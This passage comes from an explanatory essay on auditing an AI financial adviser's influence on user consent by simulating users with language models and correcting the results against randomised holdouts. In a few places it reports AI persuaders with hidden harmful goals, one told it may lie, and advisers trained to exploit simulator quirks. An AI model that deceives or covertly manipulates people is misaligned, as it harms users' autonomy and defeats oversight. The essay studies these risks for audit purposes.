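Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated person about something that the condition couldn't have changed, such as whether she had used a budgeting app before. If 50% of simulated Ruths say yes when they read the plain wording and 83% say yes when they talk with the adviser, the model isn't simulating the same person in both conditions. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control outcome.

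One of the researchers' tests is quite similar to a conversation with an AI adviser. They gave simulated users the age and sex of real readers and had each one ask an AI agent for a book recommendation. The agent was instructed to speak either favourably or unfavourably about a particular book. After several turns, the researchers asked the user how likely they were to read the book. In separate copies of the same conversation, they asked about citizenship, race, party, ideology and whether the user had heard of the book before. They repeated the test with films and ran a survey version in which a leading statement came before a political question.

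Answers to the control questions differed between conditions for most combinations of model and test. In the film test, the exceptions were the two smallest and oldest models, which Lin and colleagues suggest were worse at inferring what kind of person would have such a conversation. If so, drift won't go away as models improve, because better models infer more from the text.

Some of these differences aren't evidence of drift. Real people might also describe their politics differently after hearing a persuasive statement, so race and past experience are safer controls than ideology. Chance also produces differences. In most tests, Lin and colleagues ran each simulated user 30 times per condition. With that many runs, how often a trait appears will differ between conditions by about 10 percentage points on average, even without drift, if the trait is equally likely to be present or absent.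 An auditor could estimate the difference due to chance by comparing two sets of runs on the same text.

### Three ways to hold the person fixed

One remedy is to add more facts to the simulated user's description. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about details such as their region, income and religion after each condition, picked one set of answers at random, and added it to the user's description for both conditions. Then they ran the test again and added more facts.

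In the survey test, this reduced the drift. With books and films, it did so for many models but not all. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models, whereas facts about religion and questions closely related to the test generally reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, so the drift had affected them too.

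Lin and colleagues could invent an income for a user defined only by age and sex, but an audit of Ruth's decision needs true facts about her. Before she meets the adviser, the auditor should ask her a few questions closely related to the offer, such as whether she has ever been defrauded and which financial apps she uses. Park and colleagues found that files with more information produced less inflated effects, which fits this explanation, although they attribute part of the improvement to a more realistic spread of answers.

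Adding facts can make a simulation less accurate, because the model may give them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, they started with 14 demographic facts about each person and added measures of spending habits, financial knowledge and personality until there were 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse. If Ruth's file mentions one phishing email from 2019, simulated Ruth may refuse because of it, even if the real Ruth has forgotten it.

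Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. They point out that "the product is priced at $4" can mean either that somebody set the price at $4 or that the price happened to be $4, and the right prediction differs between the two. Adding details doesn't settle which one the researcher means. Their alternative prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. For the bank offer, the prompt would state that the company decided by chance whether Ruth would get the adviser or the plain page.

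The new prompt, which included information about randomisation, improved predictions for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and over 60%. But it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do, so the improvement may not come entirely from the information about randomisation. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large.

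Fine-tuning on real people's answers reduced the error much more. When Gui and Toubia trained the model on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, the error fell to 0.13 without the explanation of the experiment and to 0.11 with it. The explanation helped more when the training data also included records of Amazon purchases, which contain no refusals. With those records, the error was 0.23 if neither the training nor the test prompts mentioned the experiment, and 0.12 if both did. A company that trained a simulation on its own sales records would have a similar problem, because those records show what people did in situations they had chosen to be in.

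### Which errors cancel out

A biased simulation can still give the right effect if it is biased in the same way in both conditions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out a model by Perkowski that states when this happens. Let person $i$'s real answer be

$$Y_i(z)=\theta_i+\tau z+\varepsilon_i(z)$$

where $z$ is 1 with the adviser and 0 without. Here $\theta_i$ is what is stable about the person, $\tau$ is the adviser's effect, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The simulated answer adds two kinds of bias and has its own noise:

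$$\hat Y_i(z)=\theta_i+\tau z+\eta_i+\beta_z+\xi_i(z)$$

The first bias, $\eta_i$, is the simulation's error about this person, and it's the same in both conditions. The second, $\beta_z$, is an error that the prompt for one condition produces in everybody. Subtracting one condition from the other removes $\eta_i$, so the average simulated effect is

$$\tau+\beta_1-\beta_0$$

Suppose Ruth rates her comfort with the bank offer from 0 to 100.

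| | Plain wording | With the adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Ruth | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Simulation that is 15 too high throughout | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| The same, plus 10 whenever the text is reassuring | 55 | 85 | 30 |

In the second row, the simulated effect is exactly right even though both simulated answers are wrong. In the third row, the simulated effect is wrong because the reassuring tone affects only one condition.

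But consent is a yes-or-no decision, so even the harmless bias can cause errors. Suppose Ruth agrees whenever her comfort is above 50. The real Ruth refuses under the plain wording and agrees under the adviser's, so her agreement depends on the adviser. The simulation in the second row agrees both times, so the audit clears an agreement it should have flagged.

The model also assumes that the adviser has the same effect on everyone. If it did, a holdout would be enough to measure the effect on each person's comfort, and nobody would need to simulate Ruth. Perkowski considers a version in which the two biases interact, so that a prompt biases the simulation more for some people than for others. The estimated average effect is then correct only if these interactions average to zero. Suppose the true effect is 20 points for both Ruth and Omar, but the adviser's prompt makes the simulation 10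 points too high for Ruth and 10 points too low for Omar. The audit still gets the average of 20 right, but it estimates an effect of 30 for Ruth and 10 for Omar.

User drift probably depends on what each person's file leaves out, which differs from file to file. So a simulated average effect that matches a holdout would be good news for the company as a whole, but only weak evidence that the simulation has the right effect for Ruth.

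### Rewording, defaults and boxes nobody ticks

An auditor will often want to compare two texts that contain the same information. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. The researchers tested whether language models could reword news to make people on the other side of politics more receptive to it. They then repeated a study of US Republicans with 176 simulated ones, each matched to a real participant. OpenAI's o3-mini played the participants. It was given each person's age, gender, race and trust in the media, how flexible their thinking was, how strongly they identified with their group, and how familiar they were with each headline.

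As the paper's title reports, the rewording did help with real people, but the models overestimated how much. The files were short but included several facts closely related to the task, so choosing relevant facts didn't prevent the simulations from overreacting to the rewording.

Models can also react to changes that the experimenter considers minor. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Replacing one sentence of the instructions and moving it elsewhere raised the number of cooperative choices from 0 to 37 out of 40. Nakajima tested one model with no persona and didn't run the same comparison on people, so real players might have reacted as well. Li and Ji also paraphrased an intervention without changing its argument. For the message about scientific consensus, this changed GPT-4o-mini's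 error in estimating the effect on action by less than half a point. An auditor can't know in advance whether a change in wording will matter. Running the audit with several versions of the plain wording takes little compute, and if the number of dependent agreements varies a lot between versions, that number is too unreliable to use.

Defaults are a harder test. Ruth shares her bank data on an opt-in form only if she ticks a box, and on an opt-out form unless she unticks one. If she ignores the box, she refuses on the first form and agrees on the second without having changed her mind.

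The auditor usually asks the simulation to choose "agree" or "refuse", so simulated Ruth can't overlook the box. The whole form is also in the prompt, whereas a real user may never read the line with the box. And if the simulation's actions follow its attitudes as closely as they did for Li and Ji, it would not reproduce the effect of a default that changes what people do without changing what they think. The auditor could reduce the problem by describing the page and letting the simulated user choose what to do next, with "press continue without changing anything" among the options. The form's default would then determine whether that counts as agreement. Only a comparison with real users can show whether simulated ones would choose that option as often.

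### Watching one person in more than one condition

Most of these experiments put each real person in a single condition, so they can't show whether a simulation predicts how one individual reacts to a change. Asking each person about several items partly solves this problem. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, each simulated Republican read ten articles. In the survey by Gui and Toubia, each respondent saw all 40 products, each at a randomly chosen price. The same person saw high prices for some products and low prices for others, so the researchers could work out how much price mattered to her.

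Toubia and colleagues repeated this pricing study with the people in their public data set. An auditor could use those data to check whether simulations correctly predict who is more sensitive to price, not just who buys more. For consent, the equivalent test would show each volunteer 40 different data-sharing offers, half in plain wording and half with the adviser's recommendation.

Forty answers are too few to measure the adviser's effect on one person. If Ruth would accept 70% of the recommended offers and 50% of the plain ones, the effect is 20 percentage points, but with 20 offers of each kind the margin of error would be about 30. The errors for different people are largely independent, though, so with 1,000 volunteers the auditor could test whether users with larger simulated effects also tend to have larger real ones. The plain offers would have to come first, or at least on a different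 day, so that the adviser's arguments don't influence the answers to them.

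## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

If the comparison condition is plain wording, simulated Ruth only has to read one fixed text. With a rival adviser, the simulation has to play out a conversation that never happened, and nobody can write the rival's side in advance because it depends on what Ruth says.

The simulation starts with a belief, such as how comfortable Ruth is with software reading her bank statements. After the rival adviser sends its first message, the simulation updates her belief and writes a reply, which the adviser answers. This repeats until simulated Ruth decides whether to agree.

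### How one error changes the rest of the conversation

Suppose the real Ruth would answer the first message by asking about fraud, but simulated Ruth asks how long it takes to sign up. The adviser then explains the sign-up process and never makes its case about fraud. From then on, simulated Ruth is reacting to messages the real Ruth would not have received. If each simulated reply has a 10% chance of diverting the conversation like this, the chance that none of the first five does is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

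Errors can also build up when the messages stay the same. Suppose each message closes a tenth of the distance between the real Ruth's comfort and 100, but a fifth of that distance for simulated Ruth. If both start at 30, simulated Ruth is at 44 after one message and the real Ruth is at 37. After four messages, they are at 71 and 54. If Ruth agrees whenever her comfort is above 60, the audit wrongly predicts that she would agree. An error in the starting belief shrinks with each message in this example, but it can still change the predicted decision. A simulation that starts at 40 and then updates correctly reaches 61 after four messages, so it also agrees when the real Ruth would refuse.

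In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations that can test simulations in this way. They put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 controversial statements. Each person rated the statement privately, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then rated it again. Seven language models simulated the participants in two ways. In the easier version, the model wrote a person's next message after reading the real conversation up to that point. In the harder version, it received the person's demographics, first opinion and first public post, and continued from its own earlier output.

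Opinions converged much more strongly in simulated groups than in real ones. Fine-tuning three small models on real discussions reduced this excess convergence, but the models' opinions still didn't change quite as people's did.

An auditor could run both versions on Ruth's conversation with her actual adviser, because a transcript of it exists. Only the harder version is possible for the rival adviser. If simulated users tend to end up agreeing with whoever they are talking to, simulated Ruth will agree with the rival too, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that her agreement didn't depend on which adviser she had.

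Researchers rarely check for this kind of deterioration. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), most studies test a single response rather than whether a simulation stays faithful over a long interaction. The paper also describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and found that the students lacked emotional responsiveness and used language too complex for the learners they represented. A simulated bank customer who writes like that may get different arguments from an adviser than a confused or anxious real customer would.

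### Beliefs recorded after every message

Most persuasion experiments measure people's beliefs only before and after a conversation, so they can't show where in the conversation a simulation goes wrong. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs after every message. Each of 255 Americans had one conversation with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5, whose instructions allowed it to lie, argued for the statement if the person's first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

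In one part of the study, 106 people discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 changed their ratings significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, but only nine people had the unrelated conversation.

Another 84 people discussed the statement that social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group them by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 people barely moved, shifting by about 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points towards GPT-5's position, moving a long way early on and then partly back. The average shift for all 84 was about 23 points, which is far from the average in either group.

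Moore and colleagues set the algorithm to find two groups, so the result doesn't show that there are exactly two kinds of people. They acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how much people changed their minds, and that distinguishing finer patterns would take more data.

Still, an early jump followed by a partial return matters for consent. If the adviser shows its "agree" button while Ruth's belief is at its highest, it may get an agreement that it wouldn't have got ten minutes later. A simulation could match her belief at the start and end of the conversation and still miss the temporary rise between them.

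### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

A plain language model produces each of simulated Ruth's answers from the text of the conversation so far and keeps no separate record of what she currently believes. Moore and colleagues built a simulator that stores beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements, each with a probability given the statements it depends on. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid.

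The simulator handles each message from the persuader in three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It records which beliefs each argument bears on and in which direction, and scores the argument's use of logic, emotion and authority.
2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the person's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

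For an argument that supports a belief, the rule multiplies the odds of that belief by

$$1+f\,u$$

where $u$ is how strongly the argument supports it, from 0 to 1, and $f$ combines how relevant the argument is with how well its style suits the person. For an argument against the belief, the rule divides the odds by the same expression.

Suppose simulated Ruth thinks there's a 40% chance that the bank would refund her after a fraud, and the adviser argues that it would. With $f=0.5$ and $u=0.8$, the rule multiplies the odds by 1.4, so the 40% becomes 48%. Suppose also that the chance she considers the service safe is 80% if she expects a refund and 30% if she doesn't. That chance then rises from 50% to 54%. The rule limits how far one argument can move her, regardless of what the language model writes in her reply.

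Moore and colleagues used language models to propose the linked beliefs and supply the probabilities, rather than measuring real people. They also didn't build the simulated people from files on individuals. Each simulated person has a starting belief and responds to only one style of argument (logic, emotion or authority). The tests therefore mainly assess whether the simulator reacts to persuasion as humans do, rather than whether it can represent a particular person.

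They compared it with two ordinary simulations, one using a language model with a plain prompt and the other using a language model whose prompt also described the network. In the table, higher human-likeness scores and lower replay errors are better.

| Who GPT-5 tried to persuade | Human-likeness | Replay error | Extra movement when the persuader only repeats its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | not tested |
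| Bayesian-network simulator | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 |
| Language model, plain prompt | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 |

The high human-likeness scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation with the belief ratings and scored the simulated or real person from 0 to 100. The network simulator uses a smaller model from the same family, so GPT-5.4 may have rated its writing as more natural than real people's. The score of 81.3 is not significantly different from the 80.0 for real people. A high score also doesn't show that a simulated person resembles a particular individual, such as Ruth.

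The replay error is closer to what an audit needs. To measure it, Moore and colleagues started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs, ran the conversation, and measured how far the simulated beliefs ended up from the real ones. The best and worst simulators differed by only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot because it covers only one statement.

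All three simulators also had smaller errors than the human benchmark, which used one participant's outcome to predict that of another with similar starting beliefs. But another person's outcome is a noisy guess, because some people barely change their beliefs and others change them a lot. A simulator that always predicted an outcome near the middle would often have a smaller error without using any information about the individual.

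### The simulator affects which adviser looks persuasive

The last column of the table comes from a test with a deliberately bad persuader, which sent the same sentence in every turn, stating that the proposition was true or that it was false. The network simulator moved less in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, but both ordinary simulations moved more. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain language model's belief rose from 2.7% to 3.0% in response to GPT-5 and from 2.7% to 92% in response to the repeated sentence.

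Moore and colleagues then had five recent language models and the bad persuader try to persuade each simulator, with 405 conversations per pairing. The bad persuader ranked second of six against the plain language model, first against the language model that knew about the network, and last against the network simulator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the network simulator than against the other two.

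An audit comparing Ruth's adviser with a rival could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the simulator. The network simulator's ranking is more believable, because repeating a sentence should not beat a frontier model's arguments. But the test didn't try the six persuaders on real people, so the correct order of the other five is unknown. A company that trained its adviser to persuade a simulator might also reward tactics that work only on the simulator.

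Simulations can also be easier to persuade in one direction than in the other. The language model given information about the network started with a 1% belief that felons should regain the right to vote, and GPT-5 raised it to 93%. When it started at 99% and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it stayed at 99%. Over 54 matched pairs, the average gap between the two directions was 0.236 for this model, compared with 0.154 for the plain prompt and 0.077 for the network simulator. If a simulation is easier to persuade to share data than to withhold it, a cautious rival adviser will look less influential than it is.

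### Predicting the total change

A simpler method skips the individual messages and has a model predict how much a conversation changed someone's mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, using advice conversations quite similar to Ruth's. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for practical advice on topics including money and privacy. In some conditions GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either beneficial or harmful, such as getting people to give up more data. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

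Language models' predictions of these changes correlated with the real ones at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models systematically predicted too much change and others too little. Correlations of this size would help an auditor decide which users to look at first, but even at 0.5 the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation between people. The task is also easier than simulating a rival adviser, because these conversations were real.

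An auditor can't easily avoid the problem by looking for manipulative tactics in the transcript either. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion, and the results didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

### Why the audit needs a record from before the adviser spoke

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined what a simulation needs to reproduce a single belief update correctly. They had 391 people in the UK rate their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and rated their stance again, which gave 1,173 updates. Six language models then simulated each participant from their demographics, personality scores and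 familiarity with the topic.

When the models also received the participant's real starting stance, five of the six showed no significant bias in the final stances. When they had to guess the starting stance first, all six were significantly biased. They guessed too few extreme starting stances, and this error carried over into their updates.

The models were much less accurate for individuals, even when given the real starting stance. Their average error was between 0.64 and 0.90 points, which is large on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the test for bias. Every model's spread of final stances also differed significantly from the human spread. Since people often kept their original stance after reading the comments, an auditor should check whether a simulation predicts final stances better than assuming that nobody changes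 their mind.

Simulated participants changed their minds more often than real ones, but by smaller amounts. This can badly distort a count of agreements even if the average change is right. Suppose 30 of 100 real users move two points towards agreeing, while 60 of 100 simulated users move one point. The average change is 0.6 points in both groups. If all users started two points short of agreeing, 30 real users and no simulated ones would agree. If they all started one point short, 30 real users and 60 simulated ones would.

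Demographic and personality data didn't make up for a missing starting stance. When Pohl and colleagues removed those data in three of the models but kept the real starting stance, the bias didn't consistently grow or shrink.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems when models had to supply the starting belief themselves. They simulated 341 people from an earlier experiment about immigration or about oil and fuel. In each of three rounds, people rated how far they believed a statement, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could change their own rating. Twelve open-weights models were given each person's demographics and personality scores and repeated the task as that person.

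The best correlation between simulated and real starting beliefs was 0.31, and simulated changes correlated only weakly with real ones. For 11 of the 12 models, simulated changes followed other people's opinions more closely than real changes did, and the difference was significant for eight. Models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements too much. Proma and colleagues suggest this may be because two-thirds of the statements were false and these models were better at identifying the false ones.

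Proma and colleagues treated each round as a separate sample, partly so that a mistake in one round wouldn't carry over into the next. An audit of a conversation can't treat each message separately, because Ruth's belief after the first message is her starting belief for the second. Even if the auditor gives the simulation her real starting stance, the simulation has to rely on its own estimate of her stance from the second message onwards. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting deterioration "simulation drift". Their warning is based on single updates, and they did not measure drift over several rounds.

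To simulate Ruth's conversation with a rival, the auditor needs to know what she thought about sharing her bank data before any adviser spoke to her. The company could ask her to rate how comfortable she is with sharing it when she first opens the app. If it doesn't, her first message to the adviser may contain a clue, since she writes it before the adviser replies.

More information about her might help a model guess her starting stance. The studies by Pohl and colleagues and by Proma and colleagues used only short profiles, not two-hour interviews like those of Park and colleagues. But even a long interview may not cover bank data.

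Asking Ruth for her starting stance may affect what she does later. Once she has told the company that she is uncomfortable, she might stick to that answer to be consistent. Moore and colleagues raise a similar concern about their repeated ratings. A company could check for this by asking only a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how many in each half later agree.

### Playing the person or predicting her

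The auditor can tell the model to answer as Ruth or to predict what Ruth will do. This choice can matter more than which model the auditor uses. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares the two instructions using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view.

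Eight models judged every reply separately. Half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the models answered as the original poster, they were right about 54% to 59% of the time. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, did best. Scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

The models had similar overall accuracy but made different errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many replies, while GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rejected too many. All eight models rejected more replies when told to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. The table shows the change for Gemini, as a share of all its judgments.

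| | Playing the poster | Predicting the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a reply that had worked | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Accepted a reply that hadn't worked | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Total errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Replies it judged persuasive | 79.6% | 20.4% |

Gemini judged four-fifths of the replies persuasive with one instruction and only a fifth with the other, though its error rate hardly changed. An auditor who asked such a model whether a rival adviser would have persuaded each user could greatly change the result by choosing a different instruction.

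Using the same instruction for every adviser wouldn't fully solve this, because the instruction affects some arguments more than others. Switching to prediction lowered the models' acceptance of replies that used logic or evidence by 23.5 to 26 percentage points, and of other replies by 14 to 20 points. The switch would therefore alter the comparison between an adviser that cites statistics and one that appeals to emotion.

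The models also responded to different features of the arguments than people did. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced material that wasn't in their post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. Replies that appealed only to emotion changed the minds of 42% of real posters but 24% of simulated ones, although only about 1% of replies did this. A simulation with these tendencies might underestimate how much an adviser sways Ruth by playing on her fear of missing out, and overestimate how much it sways her by mentioning its expertise.

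Taking the majority answer from several models is a weak safeguard. The eight models' answers matched one another considerably more than any model's answers matched those of the real posters, so the models often made the same mistakes.

Some of the disagreement may come from limits in the data. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post, and a poster may have changed their mind without marking the reply, or only after further discussion. More information about each poster might raise the scores, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

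The simulations in these studies err in different directions. Proma and colleagues' models were mostly too easily influenced by others, while the eight models in the Reddit study became too resistant when asked to predict rather than role-play. This is another reason not to correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number.

### Months of advice and decisions with consequences

Moore and colleagues limited conversations to ten minutes, and Pohl and colleagues' participants read only three comments per topic. Ruth, however, might use her adviser for months before it suggests connecting her bank account. By then she may trust it because it was right about her phone contract, and it may be able to pick arguments that work on her. To simulate those months with a rival adviser, the auditor would have to invent hundreds of messages and the results of following the rival's advice.

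*Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for testing simulations over a longer period. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) with the same AI system in repeated conversations over four weeks. The data set contains over 30,000 turns of conversation, information about each person, and measures of persuasion from every session. Researchers could give a simulation a participant's first session and test whether it predicts their beliefs in the fourth. This test would still cover only a month, and the topics are ones where participants have little to lose by changing their minds.

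Most of this evidence is limited by low stakes, since participants only moved a slider, chose a point on a scale, or marked a Reddit reply as convincing. Ruth's decision gives a company access to her financial records, and she may well need a stronger argument to make that decision than to tell a researcher she was persuaded. The donation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would allow a better test because participants gave away real money after talking with an AI system. Researchers could base a simulation of each donor on what the donor had said beforehand, run a conversation between the simulation and the same system, and compare the simulated donation with the real one.

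## Correcting simulated answers with a randomised group of real people

A company with a randomised holdout can measure the average error in its simulations and correct for it. The correction doesn't require an accurate model because people are assigned to the holdout at random. It works whether the error comes from stereotyping, user drift or too much trust in technology.

Hullman and colleagues call this correction statistical calibration in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They contrast it with heuristic validation, in which researchers show that simulated and real answers match in one setting and then use uncorrected simulated answers in a related one. They accept heuristic validation for deciding what to test next, but it can't rule out systematic error, so it's a poor basis for an audit's findings.

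### The audit step by step

Suppose 10,000 users are about to receive the bank offer. An audit could run as follows:

1. Before launch, the auditor writes down the exact plain text, what counts as agreeing, how long users have to decide, and which model and prompt will simulate them. Otherwise the company could try ten plain wordings and report the one that makes its adviser look best.
2. Before any user meets the adviser, the company collects the users' files, including a rating of how comfortable each one is with sharing bank data.
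3. A random draw puts 400 users in the holdout. They see only the plain page, and the other 9,600 get the adviser. Users count in the group they were drawn for even if they ignore the adviser or close the page.
4. The auditor simulates how all 10,000 users would answer the plain wording, using the same model, prompt, kind of file and number of runs for everyone.
5. The auditor compares real and simulated answers in the holdout and uses the difference to correct the simulated total.
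6. The auditor reports the corrected share who would have agreed to the plain wording, the adviser's average effect with a margin of error, and the bounds on dependent agreement.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the auditor knows what the 9,600 users decided with the adviser, and Ruth's decision is useful evidence about Ruth. But nobody in the holdout has made a decision with the adviser. If the auditor adds these decisions to the files of the 9,600, their simulations will make different errors from the holdout's, and the correction won't apply to them. Any analysis that uses Ruth's actual agreement has to be done separately.

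The auditor also shouldn't use the same 400 people to choose the prompt. If the auditor tries 50 prompts and keeps the one that best matches the holdout, the error measured on the holdout will be smaller than the error for everyone else. The auditor could use 100 other people to choose the prompt, but they would add to the cost of the audit.

The auditor should also run a placebo test, using two plain wordings that got the same agreement rate from real users. With 10,000 simulated users, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than a point or two. If the simulated rates are 59% and 53%, the model is reacting to something real users ignore. The holdout can still correct the total for the wording its members read, but the auditor shouldn't trust the simulation on wordings that no real user has seen. Such false effects may be common. Hullman and colleagues report that in replications by Cui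 and colleagues, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people.

### A worked correction

In the holdout, 50% of the real people agree to the plain wording, but 58% of their simulations do. Among the simulations of all 10,000 users, 59% agree. The simulations of the holdout are 8 points too high, so the auditor takes 8 points off the total:

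$$59\%+(50\%-58\%)=51\%$$

With the adviser, 70% of users agreed, so the adviser's effect is 19 percentage points, rather than the 11 estimated from the uncorrected simulation. The correction also raises the lower bound on dependent agreement from 16% to 27% of all agreements, and the upper bound from 59% to 70%.

In general, with $N$ users, a holdout $H$ of $n$ people, real answers $Y$ and simulated answers $\hat Y$, the estimate is

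$$\hat p_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in H}\left(Y_j-\hat Y_j\right)$$

This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Because the holdout is a random sample of the users, the average error in simulating its members is an unbiased estimate of the average error for all users. The correction therefore works even if the simulations are inaccurate. For example, if the model answered "agree" for every user, the formula would give 100% + (50% − 100%), or 50%, which is the result from the holdout alone.

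### What the simulation adds to the holdout

Without any simulation, the auditor would have estimated 50% agreement and an effect of 20 points. The simulation changed both figures by only one point. It can only correct these estimates for chance differences between the holdout and users overall. Here, simulated agreement was 58% in the holdout and 59% overall, which suggests that the draw picked slightly more reluctant users than average.

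How far the auditor should adjust for that one-point gap depends on how well the simulations distinguish willing users from reluctant ones. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, describe a version with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the bank example it becomes

$$50\%+\lambda\,(59\%-58\%)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction above. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between simulated and real answers, and let $r$ be the spread of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones. With a very large number of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate, as a share of the variance from the holdout alone, is

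$$1-2\lambda\rho r+\lambda^2r^2$$

The best weight is $\rho/r$, which reduces this to $1-\rho^2$. The table shows how many people an ordinary holdout would need to match the precision of 400 people plus a simulation, if simulated answers vary as much as real ones.

| Correlation | With the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 400 | 206 |
| 0.2 | 417 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 400 |
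| 0.7 | 784 | 667 |

With 10,000 users instead of an unlimited number, the figures for the best weight are slightly lower, at 416 for a correlation of 0.2 and 755 for 0.7.

The simple correction can be less precise than using no simulation at all. It averages the differences between real and simulated answers, and if the two are nearly unrelated, each difference contains the random variation of both. When simulated answers vary as much as real ones, the simple correction, which gives the simulation a weight of 1, improves on the holdout alone only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, applying it to 400 people is only as precise as using the real answers of 250 people alone.

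At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.2, so the estimate is 50.2%. Its margin of error is 4.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the holdout alone. Allowing for that margin, the adviser's effect is between about 15 and 25 points, and dependent agreements make up between 21% and 78% of the total. The company could have got the same precision by adding 17 people to the holdout, which would have been far cheaper than collecting a long file on each of 10,000 users.

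### How much human data simulations have saved

In existing data, simulated and real answers are mostly too weakly correlated to greatly reduce the number of real people needed. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 two-condition experiments from the public data set of Toubia and colleagues and compared each person's answer with the simulated one. They measured the correlation separately from the difference between conditions, because otherwise a simulation that reproduced only the average effect would seem to predict individual answers.

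The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, the simulations reproduced the effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in real people), but the correlation was 0.003, so they gave no useful information about who would answer differently from the average. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the simulated effect went in the wrong direction.

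Wang and colleagues then asked whether simulations could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. This would require $\rho^2$ to be greater than 0.1, which means a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that threshold. Even with unlimited simulated answers, the best one would still have needed about 93% of the original number of people.

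GPT-4.1-mini had produced those simulations, and the questions often had little to do with the contents of the files. So Wang and colleagues tried newer models on a political study in which people estimated how members of the other party would rate them. The files included each person's party, which is relevant to those estimates. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. With the best weight already known, the largest average reduction in variance among the six models was 6.9%.

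Simulations can achieve higher correlations than these. With the correlation of 0.59 from the German household panel, whose questions were closer to the contents of the files, 400 people would give an estimate as precise as one from about 614 people without simulated answers.

The correction works with any prediction made before the users decided, not just one from a language model. The auditor could use the comfort rating from step 2. If that rating had a correlation of 0.5 with real decisions, a corrected estimate from 400 people would be as precise as an uncorrected one from 533.

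Simulations might also narrow the bounds on dependent agreement by sorting users into groups, but weak simulations may not narrow them at all. Suppose half the users are simulated as agreeing to the plain wording and half as refusing, and the correlation with real answers is 0.2. Then 60% of the first half and 40% of the second would really agree to it. If 74% of the first half and 66% of the second agree with the adviser, up to 71.4% of those agreements could be dependent, the same as without the groups. When overall agreement rates in the two conditions add up to more than 100%, as they do here, the upper bound falls only if the two rates add up to less than 100% in some group. They do among the wary users from the earlier example, whose rates are 50% and 20%.

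### Equivalent sample size

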